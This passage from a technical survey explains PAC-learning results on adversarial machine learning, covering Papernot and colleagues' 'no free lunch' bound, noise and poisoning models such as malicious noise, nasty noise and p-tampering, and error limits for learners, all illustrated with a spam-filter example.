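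Later work has questioned the assumptions about both the costs and what the attacker knows. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under separable costs, moving between any two inputs has zero cost in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. It defines a strategic version of the VC dimension and shows that separable costs reduce it to at most 2, which helps explain why learning was so easy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the assumption that Contestant knows the published rule exactly and instead has it estimate the rule from examples. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses the original game as defined by Hardt and colleagues, but because the best rule is intractable to find, it also studies rules that are only locally optimal.

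### The "no free lunch" bound

For their theorems, Papernot and colleagues set the costs aside. Let r* be the best honest loss, the lowest risk that any rule in H achieves on D. An attack that produces D′ is α-effective against H and D if

min R_D′(h) = r* + α,

where the minimum is over all rules h in H. So even a defender who knows D′ and picks the best rule in H for it loses α more than they would without an attack.

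Now suppose that an attacker is present with probability q, and that the defender has to choose a rule without knowing whether there is one. Any rule h in H has a loss of at least r* on D and at least r* + α on D′. Its expected loss is therefore

(1 − q)·R_D(h) + q·R_D′(h) ≥ (1 − q)·r* + q·(r* + α) = r* + qα.

Choosing at random among several rules does not help, because the average of their losses cannot be lower than the smallest loss. More data does not help either, because the bound already applies to the best rule in H. Papernot and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem, by analogy with a result about the conflict between privacy and usefulness in data analysis.

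With r* = 0.02, α = 0.30 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.05. The possibility of an attack raises the lowest achievable expected loss from 2% to 5%.

A version of the spam filter has exactly these numbers. Suppose a message is spam if it contains both "bank" and "urgent", and honest if it contains only one of them. Under D, 49% of messages contain only "bank", 49% only "urgent", and 2% both. The filter flags a message if it contains any word on its list, so no list can express this rule. The best list is the empty one, which lets everything through and misclassifies the 2% of messages that are spam.

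A spammer now sends enough extra spam to make up 32% of all mail, leaving 34% for each kind of honest message. The empty list misclassifies 32% of this mail. A list with only "bank" or only "urgent" catches the spam but also blocks honest messages that make up 34% of all mail, and a list with both words blocks honest messages that make up 68%. The lowest possible loss has risen from 0.02 to 0.32, so α = 0.30. The empty list is best with or without the attacker, so its expected loss is exactly 0.05. The operator's actual loss is 2% if there is no attacker and 32% if there is one.

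This spammer did not disguise any messages. The game's function Δ could not have produced such a D′, because it modifies messages without changing the share that is spam. But an α-effective attack can use any D′. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist and whether an attacker would have the resources to carry them out, so the theorem does not show how large α is likely to be for a given cost function.

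### Successful attacks with α = 0

Papernot and colleagues considered another definition, under which an attack is effective if it raises the loss of the rule the defender has deployed. They rejected it because the defender can often repair the damage with more data. In their example, H contains a rule very close to the truth, but an unhelpful sample has led the learner to a poor one. A sample from a different distribution, or one that includes the attacker's own examples, leads the learner to a much better rule. They wanted to count an attack as effective only if no such defence would work.

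The chosen definition excludes much ordinary evasion. Suppose that H contains the correct rule c, and that c still labels every message correctly under D′. Then c makes no mistakes on either distribution, so the lowest possible loss is zero both with and without the attack, and α = 0 whatever D′ the attacker chooses.

The deployed filter can still fail completely. Suppose that "casino" is on the correct list, but only one message in 500 is spam whose only listed word is "casino". A sample of 370 messages has a 48% chance of containing no such message. A learner that prefers the shortest list consistent with its sample may then leave "casino" out. If the list is otherwise correct, its risk is 0.2%, well within the PAC guarantee of 5%. But if a spammer sends only messages that contain "casino" and no other listed word, they all get through. The filter's loss under this D′ is 100%, while the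 theorem's lower bound is zero.

The elimination algorithm would have kept "casino", because it removes only words that appear in the honest mail in its training data. Both learners satisfy the same PAC guarantee with the same H and D, and α is zero for both, but this attack defeats only one of them.

Papernot and colleagues assume that there is enough data to make ε and δ negligible, but this does not rule out errors on inputs that never occur under D. If spam of this kind never occurs under D, the lists with and without "casino" both have zero risk, and a learner cannot distinguish them using an honest sample, however large. Papernot and colleagues make the same point earlier in the preprint, noting that a rule can be 100% accurate and still misclassify many inputs that have zero probability.

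The bound differs from the actual damage because of the order of moves. In the game, the attacker sees h and then chooses D′. In the definition of an α-effective attack, the attacker chooses D′ first, and the comparison is with the best rule for D′. Brückner and Scheffer had noted that a learner who moves second faces only a simple optimisation problem, and that this contradicts the intuition behind adversarial learning. The bound remains valid when the attacker moves second, since seeing h cannot make an attacker weaker, but it may be far below the actual damage.

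The condition on labels also matters. If a spammer removes all 20 candidate words from a message, it is still spam, but c classifies it as honest and no word list can flag it. Enough such messages would make an attack α-effective even though H contains a perfect rule for D.

### Richer classes of rules

A filter that could look for pairs of words would have no trouble with "bank" and "urgent". The second theorem generalises this remedy. Papernot and colleagues call a class H′ β-rich if it contains H and its best rule has a loss at least β lower than the best rule in H, for every distribution. If the attack is α-effective against H but the defender uses H′, the theorem states that some rule in H′ has an expected loss below

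r* + qα − β.

With β = 0.01, the figure of 0.05 would fall to 0.04.

No class can be β-rich if the definition is taken literally, because some distributions put all their weight on a single message that H already classifies correctly, and a loss of zero can't be reduced. The formal definition is even stricter. It requires the best loss in H′ to be no higher than the smaller of two numbers: the lowest loss that any rule could achieve, and the best loss in H minus β. The definition makes sense only if "smaller" is replaced with "larger". H′ then has to either lower the best loss by at least β or match the lowest loss that any rule could achieve. The theorem separately assumes that D and D′ both leave plenty of room for improvement.

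Even with this correction, the proof has a gap. It assumes that the rule in H′ that is best under D′ also gains β under D. β-richness guarantees a good rule for each distribution, but these may be different rules, and the defender has to publish one without knowing whether an attacker is present.

This can fail, for example when an attack reverses every label. Any rule that is right about a message under D is then wrong about it under D′, so if q = 0.3, no rule has an expected loss below 0.3. If r* = 0.4, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, an H′ that contains every possible rule satisfies the corrected definition. The theorem then implies that some rule has a loss below 0.4 + 0.03 − 0.3 = 0.13, which is impossible.

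A weaker condition rescues the theorem. H′ does not have to improve on H for every distribution. It only has to contain a single rule that beats the best rule in H by β on both D and D′. The expected loss of that rule is at most

(1 − q)·(r* − β) + q·(r* + α − β) = r* + qα − β.

In the example with "bank" and "urgent", the rule that flags messages containing both words meets this condition for any β up to 0.02. It makes no mistakes on either distribution, so its actual loss is zero.

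Papernot and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If the attacker finds an effective attack on H′, the first theorem applies again. A richer class also needs more data. If the 20-word filter can list pairs of words as well as single words, there are 210 possible entries, and the number of messages needed in the realizable case rises from 370 to 3,004. When the amount of data is fixed, the defender has to find a compromise by experiment.

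They also argue that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, since nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right about every possible input. This holds only if the inputs contain enough information to determine the label. The spammer who removes all 20 words defeats every filter that looks only at those words, however rich its class of rules.

### Attacks that no altered distribution describes

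If poisoning only replaces D with D′, the sample still consists of independent draws, now from D′. This reasonably describes an attacker who contributes a fixed share of the messages without looking at the others.

This description does not fit an attacker who reads the whole sample before deciding which messages to replace. Whether the attacker replaces a particular message may depend on the other 369, so the messages are no longer independent draws from a single D′. A distribution over whole samples could describe the attack, but the PAC proof requires independent messages.

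In evasion, the attacker chooses Δ after seeing h, so D′ depends on which h the defender publishes. An operator who retrains a spam filter on the spam that got past it has prepared for the old D′, but spammers may respond to the new filter with different messages. Papernot and colleagues similarly say that adversarial training, which they call non-adaptive, may leave a model vulnerable to methods of attack it wasn't trained against.

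An attacker who only extracts information from the model changes neither distribution. If the attacker sends the filter 20 one-word messages and works out its word list, everyone else's mail stays the same, and so does the filter's risk on D. Papernot and colleagues claim only that most attacks arise from changes to D. For privacy, they turn to differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. Its definition compares two data sets that differ in a single record and does not involve a data-generating distribution.

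A contractor who tampers with the training algorithm can also leave both distributions unchanged. As the preprint states it, the PAC guarantee requires training to return a rule close to the one with the fewest errors on the sample, and the contractor breaks this condition.

### What remained in 2018

Papernot and colleagues released their survey as a preprint titled *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, but had dropped "Towards the Science of" by the time they published it at a conference in 2018. The preprint's list of contributions described its classification of attacks and defences "as informed elements of PAC learning theory" and included the "no free lunch" theorem. The 2018 list mentions neither PAC theory nor the theorem. The new abstract treats the theory as a direction for future work, saying that a theoretical understanding of how sensitive learning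 algorithms are to their data, "à la PAC theory", will help to create a science of the subject.

In the later version of their paper, Papernot and colleagues removed both theorems, the game with modification costs and the section on PAC learning from the body. They still write that poisoning can be seen as altering the distribution behind the training data and evasion as modifying the one encountered in use, but they no longer call this an interpretation in the PAC model. They also kept the Kearns–Li bound on corrupted training data and still discuss defences under the heading of robustness to "distribution drifts". The letter D still appears, but without a definition, and on a later page it stands for the set of permitted inputs.

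In both the 2016 and 2018 versions of their paper, Papernot and colleagues say that a model needs complexity to be robust, although complexity also gives attackers more to exploit. In 2016 they supported this by referring readers to the section containing their theorems. They repeat the conclusion in 2018 without the theorems, and add that it may indicate a fundamental disadvantage for the defender. Elsewhere in the 2018 version they are more cautious, warning for instance that the known bounds on the difference between training and test performance are often loose, which makes it hard to quantify the effect of poisoning.

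Later that year, Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, still described defending against poisoned or disguised inputs as coping with data from outside the distribution of interest. He observed that an attacker's work is generally much easier when the defender has to commit first. But he thought that security still lacked a formal framework comparable to differential privacy, and was unsure whether such a framework should cover both attacks on training and attacks on models in use. He listed the relationship between poisoning, noisy data and distribution drift as an open question, although he and his co-authors had treated poisoning as a change of distribution in the preprint.

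## Corrupted training data and the error it forces

Papernot and colleagues described poisoning as a switch from D to some D′ and left open how large the damage α would be. Since 1985, learning theorists have studied a more specific version of this problem, in which they specify how an honest sample becomes corrupted and then work out how low a learner can keep its error on honest mail. That error depends heavily on the type of corruption. A filter can still learn to any accuracy when random noise flips 40% of its labels, but an attacker who writes 10% of its training messages can, in the worst case, hold the filter's error at 11% however much mail it collects.

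### Three questions about the corruption

A corruption model specifies whether only the label or the whole message may change, whether chance or an adversary picks the examples to corrupt, and what limits their number. Unless stated otherwise, H contains a rule c that labels all honest mail correctly. A learner's error always means its risk on honest mail from D, even though its sample is corrupt.

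Random classification noise is the mildest model. Each label flips with probability η, independently of everything else, as if users sometimes clicked the wrong button. Under Massart noise, the flip probability depends on the message but never exceeds some bound below one half. For example, people mislabel borderline newsletters more often than blatant spam.

In malicious classification noise, each example is selected at random with probability η, and an adversary chooses whether to flip the label of each selected example. In Valiant's malicious noise, the adversary can also replace the message with anything. This adversary knows the target concept c, the distribution D and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power.

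In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary see the whole clean sample, then choose both which examples to replace and what to replace them with. The number of replacements is random and averages ηm. In nasty classification noise, the same adversary can change only labels. In agnostic noise, a closely related model, the adversary commits in advance to a false labelling that disagrees with c on at most a share η of D.

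P-tampering is a form of clean-label corruption. Each training example has probability p of being open to tampering. The adversary may replace such an example, but only with a correctly labelled one that could occur under the data distribution D.

The last column of the table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee with unlimited data if it must output a deterministic rule (one that always gives the same answer for the same message).

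| Model | What may change | Who picks the examples | Limit on the amount | Lowest guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Label, which always flips | Chance | Probability η < 1/2 | Close to 0 |
| Massart noise | Label, which always flips | Chance, at a rate that depends on the message | Every rate at or below a bound under 1/2 | Close to 0 |
| Malicious classification noise | Label, if the adversary wishes | Chance | Probability η < 1/2 | Close to 0 |
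| Malicious noise | Message and label | Chance | Probability η | η/(1−η) |
| Nasty classification noise | Label | Adversary, after seeing the sample | A share η on average | 2η |
| Nasty noise | Message and label | Adversary, after seeing the sample | A share η on average | 2η |
| p-tampering | Message; the label stays correct | Chance | Probability p < 1 | Close to 0 |

Diochnos lists several variants. Class-conditional noise has one rate for spam and another for honest mail, and either rate may exceed one half if the two sum to less than one. Tsybakov noise allows the rate to approach one half for a small share of messages. A hybrid model combines random label flips with a smaller amount of malicious noise.

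### Random label errors

ERM copes with random label errors because they penalise every rule in the same way. A rule h with risk R(h) disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the label is right and h is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)·R(h), or the label is false and h is right, which has probability η·(1 − R(h)). Together these give

disagreement rate of h = η + (1 − 2η)·R(h).

As long as η is below one half, a rule with a higher risk also has a higher disagreement rate. The noise therefore does not change the ranking of the rules, even if no rule in H is perfect.

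It does bring the rules closer together. When η = 0.2, the correct word list disagrees with 20% of the labels and a list with a risk of 5% disagrees with 23%. When η = 0.4, the figures are 40% and 41%. The learner needs enough messages to tell such rates apart, which means estimating each one to within half the gap, or ε(1 − 2η)/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, an estimate from m messages misses by ξ or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mξ²). Adding up this probability over all the rules in H gives the bound of Angluin and Laird:

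m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For the filter with 20 candidate words, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 42,581 messages at η = 0.2 and 383,226 at η = 0.4. This ninefold increase comes entirely from the (1 − 2η)² term. Clean data needed only 370 messages, but comparing the noisy cases with that figure exaggerates the effect of noise, because the formula gives 15,330 even at η = 0. Diochnos cites a sharper bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². At η = 0.5 the labels are random, so no amount of data helps.

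An operator rarely knows η, but the formula also works with an upper bound on it, and Angluin and Laird showed how to find one. The correct list has a disagreement rate of exactly η, the lowest of any list, so the lowest rate in a large sample is a good estimate of η. Their procedure tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with more data each time, and stops when the guess is safely above the lowest rate observed. If η is 0.2, the filter's operator would typically stop at 3/8 after 3,267 messages. But using 3/8 instead of 0.2 in the formula raises the requirement from 42,581 messages to 245,265.

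Finding the best list may still take too long when the vocabulary is large. The elimination algorithm is fast but unusable here, since a single false label can make it strike out a correct word. Diochnos outlines a repair that relies on statistics instead of single examples. All mail containing a word from the correct list is spam, so only a share η of it is labelled "honest". The share is higher for a word that also occurs in honest mail. The learner strikes out words whose share is clearly above η and ignores words too rare to matter.

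This kind of repair does not work for every class of rules. A rule that depends on whether a message contains an odd number of certain words is easy to learn from clean data. Researchers widely believe that random label errors make such a rule computationally hard to learn, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes whose security relies on this assumption.

### Uneven errors and chosen errors

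Under Massart noise, a mistake on message x adds 1 − 2η(x) to a rule's disagreement rate, so mistakes on messages with noisier labels add less. The correct rule still has the lowest disagreement rate. Any rule with a risk of ε or more has a rate at least ε(1 − 2η_b) higher, where η_b is the upper bound on η(x). The same sample size formula works if η_b replaces η.

However, uneven label errors can change the order of the other rules. Suppose one list is wrong on 10% of mail, all of it confusing mail that users mislabel 40% of the time, and another is wrong on 5% of mail, all of which users label correctly. The first list disagrees with the labels on 2 percentage points more mail than the correct list does, and the second on 5 points more. If H contained only these two lists, ERM would choose the first, even though it is wrong twice as often. Real filters have no perfect rule for ERM to choose,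 so uneven label errors are more dangerous for them than the table suggests.

The sample bound stays the same if an adversary decides which of the picked labels to flip. Diochnos gives the proof, which he credits to Sloan. Under random noise, every picked label is flipped, and with enough data the correct rule disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. Each picked label that the adversary leaves unflipped removes one disagreement from the correct rule and at most one from any other, so the correct rule's lead cannot shrink. Diochnos remarks that the name "malicious" is odd, because this kind of noise generally produces fewer false labels than the random kind.

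### What an attacker can do by writing messages

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assumed worst-case errors. They saw no point in assuming that errors take a convenient form when the learner must already cope with every distribution, and faulty hardware may fail rarely but corrupt data unpredictably when it does. They proved a limit on learning under such errors using what they called the method of induced distributions, which finds two rules and a way of corrupting the data so that the corrupted data look the same to the learner whichever rule is correct.

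Their original proof gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos adapts it to a single source, and his version is easy to illustrate with spam. One list contains only "lottery", and the other contains "lottery" and "pills". Under D, a message contains just "lottery" with probability 1 − ε and just "pills" with probability ε, where ε is less than one half. The two lists give different labels only to the "pills" messages. A learner must classify both kinds of message correctly to get an error strictly below ε.

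Whenever chance hands the attacker an example, the attacker submits a "pills" message with the wrong label. The learner then sees

- a "lottery" message labelled spam, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- a "pills" message with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)·ε;
- a "pills" message with the wrong label, with probability η.

The two kinds of "pills" example are equally common when η = (1 − η)·ε, that is, when

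η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this corruption rate, the data looks the same whether "pills" belongs on the list or not. The learner will therefore give the same answer, or choose among answers with the same probabilities, in both cases. No single rule is right in both, so in at least one of them the learner fails with probability one half or more. Neither a larger sample nor more computing power changes this. An attacker who controls a larger share of the examples can cause the same failure by leaving the extra ones unaltered.

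For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. In a typical sample of 1,100 messages, the attacker writes 100. The learner sees 900 "lottery" messages and 200 "pills" messages, with half of the "pills" messages labelled "spam" and half labelled "honest". A learner with a stricter error target tolerates less corruption. For example, it cannot guarantee an error below 1% once the attacker controls 0.99% of the examples.

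Solving the formula for the error shows that an attacker with rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η) on any deterministic rule. ERM comes as close to this error as the sample size allows. The correct rule disagrees with at most about a share η of the sample, so the rule that ERM picks does too. Even if all those disagreements fall on the honest messages, which make up a share 1 − η of the sample, ERM's rule is wrong about at most about η/(1 − η) of them.

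When dictionary attack messages made up 1% of its training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages, or 18% of all mail if half of it is spam. If some rule in H were perfect, any attacker with the same share could have raised ERM's error by only about 1 percentage point. Real mail has no perfect rule, and ERM may take too long to run, but the gap between 18% and 1% suggests that most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes scores words.

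A learner needs much more data as η approaches the limit. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, proved that if η is below ε/(1 + ε) by Δ, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. This expression omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it is useful mainly for comparisons. With ε = 0.1 and d = 20, it is about 2,700 when η is 8% and 143,000 when η is 9%.

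A nasty attacker can do roughly twice as much damage. In the "pills" example, the malicious attacker cannot remove the honest "pills" messages and has to match their number with false ones, while the nasty attacker can flip the labels on half of the honest ones. If "pills" messages make up 2η of the mail, changing a share η of the sample is enough to make their labels useless, and a deterministic rule may then be wrong on all 2η. ERM again matches the limit, because its rule disagrees with at most a share η of the corrupted sample, and undoing the attacker's changes can add at most another η.

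### Tossing a coin

When the learner cannot tell whether "pills" belongs on the list, it can use a filter that tosses a coin for each message containing "pills". This filter is wrong about half of those messages whichever list is correct, so its error is ε/2, while a deterministic filter risks an error of ε.

This example suggests that randomised predictors could halve the malicious-noise limit in general, but proving it took a long time. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes an algorithm that tolerates slightly more than ε/(1 + ε) with on the order of d/ε examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no predictor can get below half of η/(1 − η). They could reach half only with a sample larger than the number of possible messages, and with a sample proportional to d they got down to six sevenths. Blanc (2026), in *Robust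 Learning with Optimal Error*, closed the gap. His algorithm achieves an error of at most

½·η/(1 − η) + ε

with O(d/ε²) examples, meaning at most a constant times d/ε². Here ε is the excess over the limit instead of the total error.

The learner does not know which messages are honest, so the algorithm looks for a predictor that would do well whichever rule in H is correct. In effect, Blanc's condition requires that, for every rule c in H, the predictor's expected number of mistakes on messages whose labels agree with c is at most half the number of messages whose labels disagree with c. If c is the correct rule, only the attacker's messages can disagree with it, and there are at most about ηm of those. All of the roughly (1 − η)m honest messages agree with it. The predictor's expected number of mistakes on the honest messages is therefore at most about ηm/2, which gives an error rate of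 at most about half of η/(1 − η).

In the sample of 1,100 messages, each list labels 1,000 correctly and 100 wrongly, so the predictor may make 50 mistakes on the 1,000. Tossing a coin for "pills" produces exactly 50, an error of 5%.

To find such a predictor, the algorithm keeps a weighted collection of rules from H and lets them vote on each message. In each round, it finds the rule that violates the condition most, by solving an ERM problem with weighted examples, and shifts some weight to that rule. It needs only about 1/ε rounds. The predictor amplifies the majority, so if rules with three quarters of the weight label a message "spam", it does the same with a probability of at least five sixths. If the weight is evenly split, it labels the message "spam" with a probability of one half.

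Blanc builds his predictors from majority votes among up to seven rules, so the result is no longer a word list. He proves that a random choice among single rules from H can't always reach the limit.

The same algorithm lowers the limit for nasty noise from 2η to 3η/2, which is the best possible if the learner doesn't know D. If the nasty attacker can change only labels, a different algorithm achieves an error of η. For η = 5%, a deterministic rule can have an error of 5.3% under malicious noise and 10% under nasty noise, and randomising reduces these to 2.6% and 7.5%.

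All these figures are averages over honest mail. A spammer who finds a message that the filter blocks only half the time can send it again, so blocking at random is a poor defence against a persistent sender.

### Attacks that use only correct labels

In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) asked what an attacker can achieve without any false labels. Checking labels by hand will not expose such an attack, and every planted message could have arrived by chance.

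The attacker has very little effect on the average error. If H contains the correct rule, a learner that outputs any rule with no mistakes on the sample still succeeds, for every p below 1. The correct rule makes no mistakes on correct examples, and the learner can output a bad rule only if it also fits the examples that the attacker, by chance, could not change. At p = 0.5, the spam filter needs about 850 messages instead of 370 to keep its chance of failure near 1%. Under malicious noise, an attacker who controlled the same share of examples could make the labels worthless.

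The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which also used correct labels, would not have affected the elimination algorithm, which learns only from honest mail. However, the theorem assumes that H contains a perfect rule, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open what happens when it doesn't.

The attacker can do more against one chosen message. Suppose that, without an attack, a deterministic learner would get this message wrong with probability μ, because some samples lead it astray. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an attack that raises the probability to almost

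μ / (1 − p + pμ).

If μ is 10%, this is 11% for p = 0.1, 18% for p = 0.5 and 53% for p = 0.9. The attack works against any learner and under any D, as long as μ is above zero. Whenever the attacker gains control of an example by chance, they draw a candidate from D and simulate the rest of the training to estimate how likely the final rule is to fail on the target. They tend to reject candidates that make failure less likely and draw again. An even weaker attacker, who can only keep an example or redraw it once, still raises the chance of failure from 10% to 14% at p = 0.5.

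These guarantees hold against every learner, but a particular learner may be easier to fool. Without an attack, the shortest-list filter in the "casino" example has a 48% chance of leaving that word out, because its 370 training messages may include no spam that "casino" alone would catch. An attacker with p = 0.5 can raise this chance to 69% by replacing every message they receive with a correctly labelled one of some other kind, whereas the formula guarantees only 65%.

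Random selection protects the learner here because it often leaves a "casino" message unchanged. An attacker who could choose which examples to replace would need only the one or two that mattered. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that such an attacker can defeat PAC learning using only correctly labelled examples.

### Less extreme distributions

The Kearns–Li proof assumes a mailbox with only two kinds of message, which is unrealistic. Diochnos concedes that requiring success under every distribution is often a weakness of PAC learning, since it allows negative results that rest on artificial distributions. Servedio defends the requirement on the grounds that little may be known about the setting in which a learner has to perform. Spam filtering provides another reason for the requirement, because spammers write many of the messages in the honest distribution D and so partly control it.

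The proof also works without the two-message mailbox, as long as H contains two rules that disagree about a sizeable share of the mail. Suppose that each of the 20 words occurs in each message independently with probability one half, and that the learner knows this. If one list contains "lottery" and "pills" and another also contains "casino", they disagree about messages that contain "casino" but neither "lottery" nor "pills". These messages make up one eighth of all mail.

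A malicious attacker with η = 1/9 can submit mislabelled random messages of this kind until half of all such messages have the wrong label. The learner can detect that there are too many of them, but it can't determine which half of the labels is correct. Its error will be at least 6.25% in one of the two cases, or 12.5% if it must output a word list.

But if the operator also knows that the correct list has at least five words, the attacker cannot force an error above 3.1%, because the operator can use a filter that flags everything, which stays within that limit and needs no training data. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on the share of mail that the plausible rules classify differently, and a general theorem cannot determine that share for a particular mailbox.

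Blanc's results show that, against nasty noise, knowing D lowers the error limit for randomised predictors from 3η/2 to η. A nasty attacker can change how often each kind of message appears, and a learner that knows D can detect this. For each rule c, Blanc's learner estimates how many examples the attacker must have changed if c is correct. It counts the messages whose labels disagree with c and those of kinds that are more common than expected under D. It then looks for a predictor whose error against each c is no higher than the estimate for that c.

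The operator can do this with a clean sample of unlabelled mail, somewhat larger than the labelled one, instead of a full description of D. The main drawback is computing time. Blanc's other learners are efficient if ERM is, but he leaves open whether an efficient learner can achieve η here.

Blanc also traces the large gap between deterministic and randomised rules to cases where a single message accounts for much of the mail drawn from D. If no message is that common, the operator can toss a coin in advance for every possible message and record the results, which gives a deterministic rule with about the same error as the randomised one. Blanc adds that in practice one could memorise the labels of very common messages, though that works only if the attacker has not corrupted those labels. A filter that checks only 20 words is particularly exposed, because it cannot distinguish between messages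 that contain the same combination of those words. Repeated inputs are far rarer for a filter that uses the whole text.

Knowing the distribution D can also widen the gap between malicious and nasty noise when the learner must be efficient. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that for learners that must work for every D, an efficient algorithm for malicious noise always yields one for nasty noise, with somewhat higher error. For a fixed D, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some classes can be learned efficiently at one rate of malicious noise but not at even a thousandth of that rate of nasty noise.

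## What the attacker sees and chooses before corrupting the data

A nasty attacker can see the whole training sample and then choose which examples to corrupt, while a malicious attacker can do neither. An attacker may also know in advance which message they want the finished filter to get wrong. Researchers use "poisoning" for attacks with any combination of these powers, although the powers differ greatly in how much error they let an attacker force.

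### Choosing which examples to corrupt

Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by whether the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Under noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may corrupt as the data is generated, and there is no fixed budget. A poisoning adversary has a budget from the start and selects the examples itself.

He illustrates the difference with rules that depend only on how many features are present, which for the spam filter means how many of the 20 candidate words a message contains. Suppose that each word occurs in each message independently with probability one half. For each word count, ERM then gives all messages with that count whichever label is more common among them in the sample.

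Messages with exactly five or six of the words make up 5.2% of this mail, or about 518 messages in a sample of 10,000. An attacker who flips slightly more than half of the labels at each of these two counts, about 260 in all, reverses the filter's decision on every such message. Changing 2.6% of the labels has produced an error of 5.2%. Diochnos proves that a budget slightly above ε/2 is enough to push ERM's error to ε, for any ε below one half, if the sample is large and there are many features. (With many features, each count covers only a small share of the mail, so the attacker can assemble a set of counts whose total is barely above ε.)

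A random choice of the same number of labels would have included only about 13 of the 518 messages. An attacker who could flip a random 40% of all labels would reach about 207 of the 518, leaving most of them correct. This is why ERM can tolerate malicious classification noise at any rate below one half.

Researchers draw the line between noise and poisoning in different places. Diochnos classes nasty noise as poisoning, whereas Blanc and colleagues call it a noise model. Nasty noise as originally defined does not fit Diochnos's criteria perfectly, because the attacker chooses which examples to replace but the number they may replace is random. The randomness makes little difference, since Blanc and colleagues show how to turn a learner that copes with a fixed number of replacements into one that copes with a random number. By the same criteria, p-tampering is noise, although Mahloujifar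 and his co-authors called it an attack. Anyone would say that a spammer who writes a share of the training mail is poisoning the filter, but malicious noise describes the spammer better than nasty noise does, because the spammer cannot alter or remove other people's messages.

### Adding examples and removing them

A nasty attacker removes honest examples and puts false ones in their place, while a malicious attacker can, roughly speaking, only add examples. If computing time is unlimited, the ability to remove honest examples increases the learner's error by at most a constant factor, because ERM gets close to the error limits for both kinds of noise. Blanc and colleagues asked whether the increase is larger when the learner has to be computationally efficient.

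For learners that must succeed under every distribution, it does not. Given an efficient algorithm that achieves error ε at malicious noise rate η, they construct another whose error at the same rate of nasty noise is at most

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η).

When η = 5%, the formula converts the malicious-noise limit for deterministic rules to an error of 10.1%, barely above their nasty-noise limit of 10%.

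The proof treats additions and removals separately. The original learner already handles additions. Removals have the same effect as a change in the distribution D. If the attacker removes most of the honest messages that contain "pills", the rest look like a sample from a mailbox where such messages are rare. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that one, so its error on the remaining mail is at most ε. It may be wrong about everything the attacker removed, which is at most a share η of the mail, so the formula includes an extra η.

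So far this covers only an attacker who alters the distribution without looking at the sample. Blanc and colleagues extend it to an attacker who does look, by having the learner train on a random part of a larger sample. The amount of data needed then grows too fast as the allowed chance of failure δ shrinks. The usual remedy is to train several filters on separate parts of the sample, then use another part to test them and pick a good one. This works with honest data but not here. A nasty attacker who sees all the parts can coordinate changes across them, so the filters may fail together and the test may favour a bad one. Blanc and colleagues therefore found a different way to reduce δ, which nobody had previously done for nasty noise.

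The argument about removals fails if the learner only has to succeed under one fixed distribution, because the remaining mail no longer follows that distribution. For any ratio r, however large, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn under the uniform distribution at some malicious noise rate η. At nasty noise rate η/r, no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on the same class. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

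Each rule in this class hides a secret key. The labels of some messages encode the key in an error-correcting code that repeats each bit many times. The labels of the other messages come from a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can add messages that give the wrong value for a bit, but the honest messages are still there. The learner sees both values and knows the bit has been tampered with, so the attacker has only erased it. A nasty attacker can change all the messages that reveal the bit, which turns a 1 into a 0 without the learner being able to tell.

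Blanc and colleagues chose a code whose codewords contain very few 1s. Under nasty noise, an attacker with a tiny corruption budget can change every 1 to a 0, so the learner sees only 0s, whatever the key. But the code can still be decoded after a large share of its bits are erased, so under malicious noise the learner can narrow the keys to a short list and test each one on the pseudorandom labels.

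The nasty attacker in this proof doesn't need to see the sample, only to know the rule and relabel every message that reveals a 1. The gap therefore comes from the power to remove uncorrupted evidence. The construction also doesn't contradict the result for learners that must work under every distribution. No such learner could handle this class even with uncorrupted data, since the distribution D might leave out the messages that reveal the key.

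The learner in the construction does better by detecting contradictions, but many learners ignore them. Adding the same message twice, once labelled "spam" and once "honest", does not affect ERM's choice, because every rule gets exactly one of the two wrong. It does affect the elimination algorithm, which would strike out every word in the message. If an efficient learner that ignores contradictions tolerates malicious noise at rate η under some distribution, Blanc and colleagues show how to tolerate nasty noise at any rate below η/2 under the same distribution, with almost the same error.

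The factor of two arises because a malicious attacker needs two additions to imitate one replacement. The attacker first adds a copy of the honest message with the opposite label, which cancels it, and then adds the false message. Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that no better factor holds in general. They designed their class so that a learner benefits from taking contradictions into account, and they leave open whether this is true of any natural class.

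### Seeing the sample first

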